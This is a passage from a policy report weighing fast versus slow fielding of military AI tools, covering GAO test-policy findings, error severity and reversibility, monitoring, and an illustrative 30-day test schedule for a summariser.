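Few people in this dispute argue for one long test before release and none afterwards. Callahan, whose employer sells AI evaluations, calls a single check before deployment "dangerously insufficient", and the January strategy also relies on constant feedback. In December 2025 GAO compared Pentagon test policy with leading companies' practice and concluded that weapons programmes could move faster if they involved testers early, tested in repeated rounds and asked users for comments throughout. MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies* reports that the department fully accepted 7 of the 13 recommendations, partly accepted 5 and rejected 1,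 which would have required the Navy to include continuous user input in its test plans.

Officials and the senators disagree mainly about which mistakes are acceptable while people learn. That depends partly on whether people can undo them. A programme can return to an old model in minutes, but it can't take back a boarding or a strike. Officials who defend speed tend to be thinking of the software, while the senators are thinking of what people do with its output.

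Severity matters just as much. People have to use the tool about 20,000 times to see a fault 20 times if it occurs once in 1,000 uses. Finding a fault this way is acceptable if it spoils draft memos and the damage takes a few hours of editing to fix, but not if each occurrence could send armed sailors to the wrong ship. Anduril's defence of failing in trials applies to a test range, where engineers expect failures and can limit the damage.

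Learning from use also requires somebody to notice the errors, and users of a language model often won't. The case for fielding quickly therefore depends more on monitoring than the case for delay does. If three in ten project officials don't know whether monitoring will take place, their projects can't yet count on learning from use.

The argument for speed is clearly better for a tool that drafts memos about leave, because the officer can see and correct its errors, and a month without it is a real loss. The argument for delay is better for a tool that identifies a ship's cargo before a boarding, because a mistake may do permanent harm and the analyst may not notice it. Shift notes fall in between and suit a limited release to trained users. No public study compares the error rates of military AI tools released quickly with those released slowly, so these judgements rest on reasoning about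 each use, and a good comparison could change them.

### What fits into 30 days

A programme can test a lot in 30 days if the stack is already approved and only the model changes. This schedule for the summariser uses invented figures and assumes the test cases and answer keys are ready.

| Days | Work |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | Automated tests on held-out cases, including refusals, output format, speed and old failures |
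| 3–9 | Four specialists mark 300 replayed batches, and a red team tries hostile documents |
| 10–12 | Twelve analysts each review 50 answers, 10 of them with planted errors |
| 13–26 | Shadow operation on 140 live batches |
| 27–30 | An independent reviewer examines the updated assurance case, and the commander decides |

At 20 minutes a batch, the marking takes 100 hours, or five hours a day for each specialist over a working week. The plan is fast mostly because of work done earlier. A programme that first has to write its test cases will not have finished them by day 30.

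The plan also leaves almost no time to fix faults. If on day 9 specialists found a fault like the double-counted corrections, repairing it and running a new replay would use up most of the time set aside for shadow operation. Managers who have promised a fielding date will then be tempted to skip the shadow run, even though it exposed the late summaries.

Some tests don't fit into a month. The first group of trained analysts worked for 30 working days, or about six weeks. Units usually plan field exercises months ahead. It takes several months to find out whether analysts remember their training and whether they lose the skill of writing summaries themselves. Testing in a quiet month also reveals little about performance in a crisis, and a month of testing can't support a claim of 99.999% reliability, for the statistical reasons given earlier.

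A completely new stack needs much longer. In the staged example, the stages from shadow operation to wider release took nearly five months, but the first analysts could start low-stakes work after shadow operation.

Testers can gain time without dropping tests. A vendor could give government testers a new model two weeks before its public release, which would give them 44 days instead of 30. The strategy already directs the former CDAO to agree a delivery schedule with vendors, and that schedule could include early access. Agencies can also test AI products before awarding a contract. Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes* describes federal guidance that they should do this, using data held back for testing, though GAO found that agencies struggle with early testing.

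Programmes can also release a new model for some uses and not others. The 30-day target does not require every task to move to the new model at once. On day 30 the headquarters could open it for drafting memos and keep the old version for shift notes until the remaining tests are complete. A buyer asking a vendor to keep the old version running can cite Memorandum 11, which requires agencies to ensure that no company can materially change a system their people depend on without the government's knowledge and approval.

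If the Barrier Removal Board waives one of the tests, the assurance case should list that test as a gap, with the name of the official who approved the waiver. The commander who signs can then decide whether to limit the system's use until someone has run the test.
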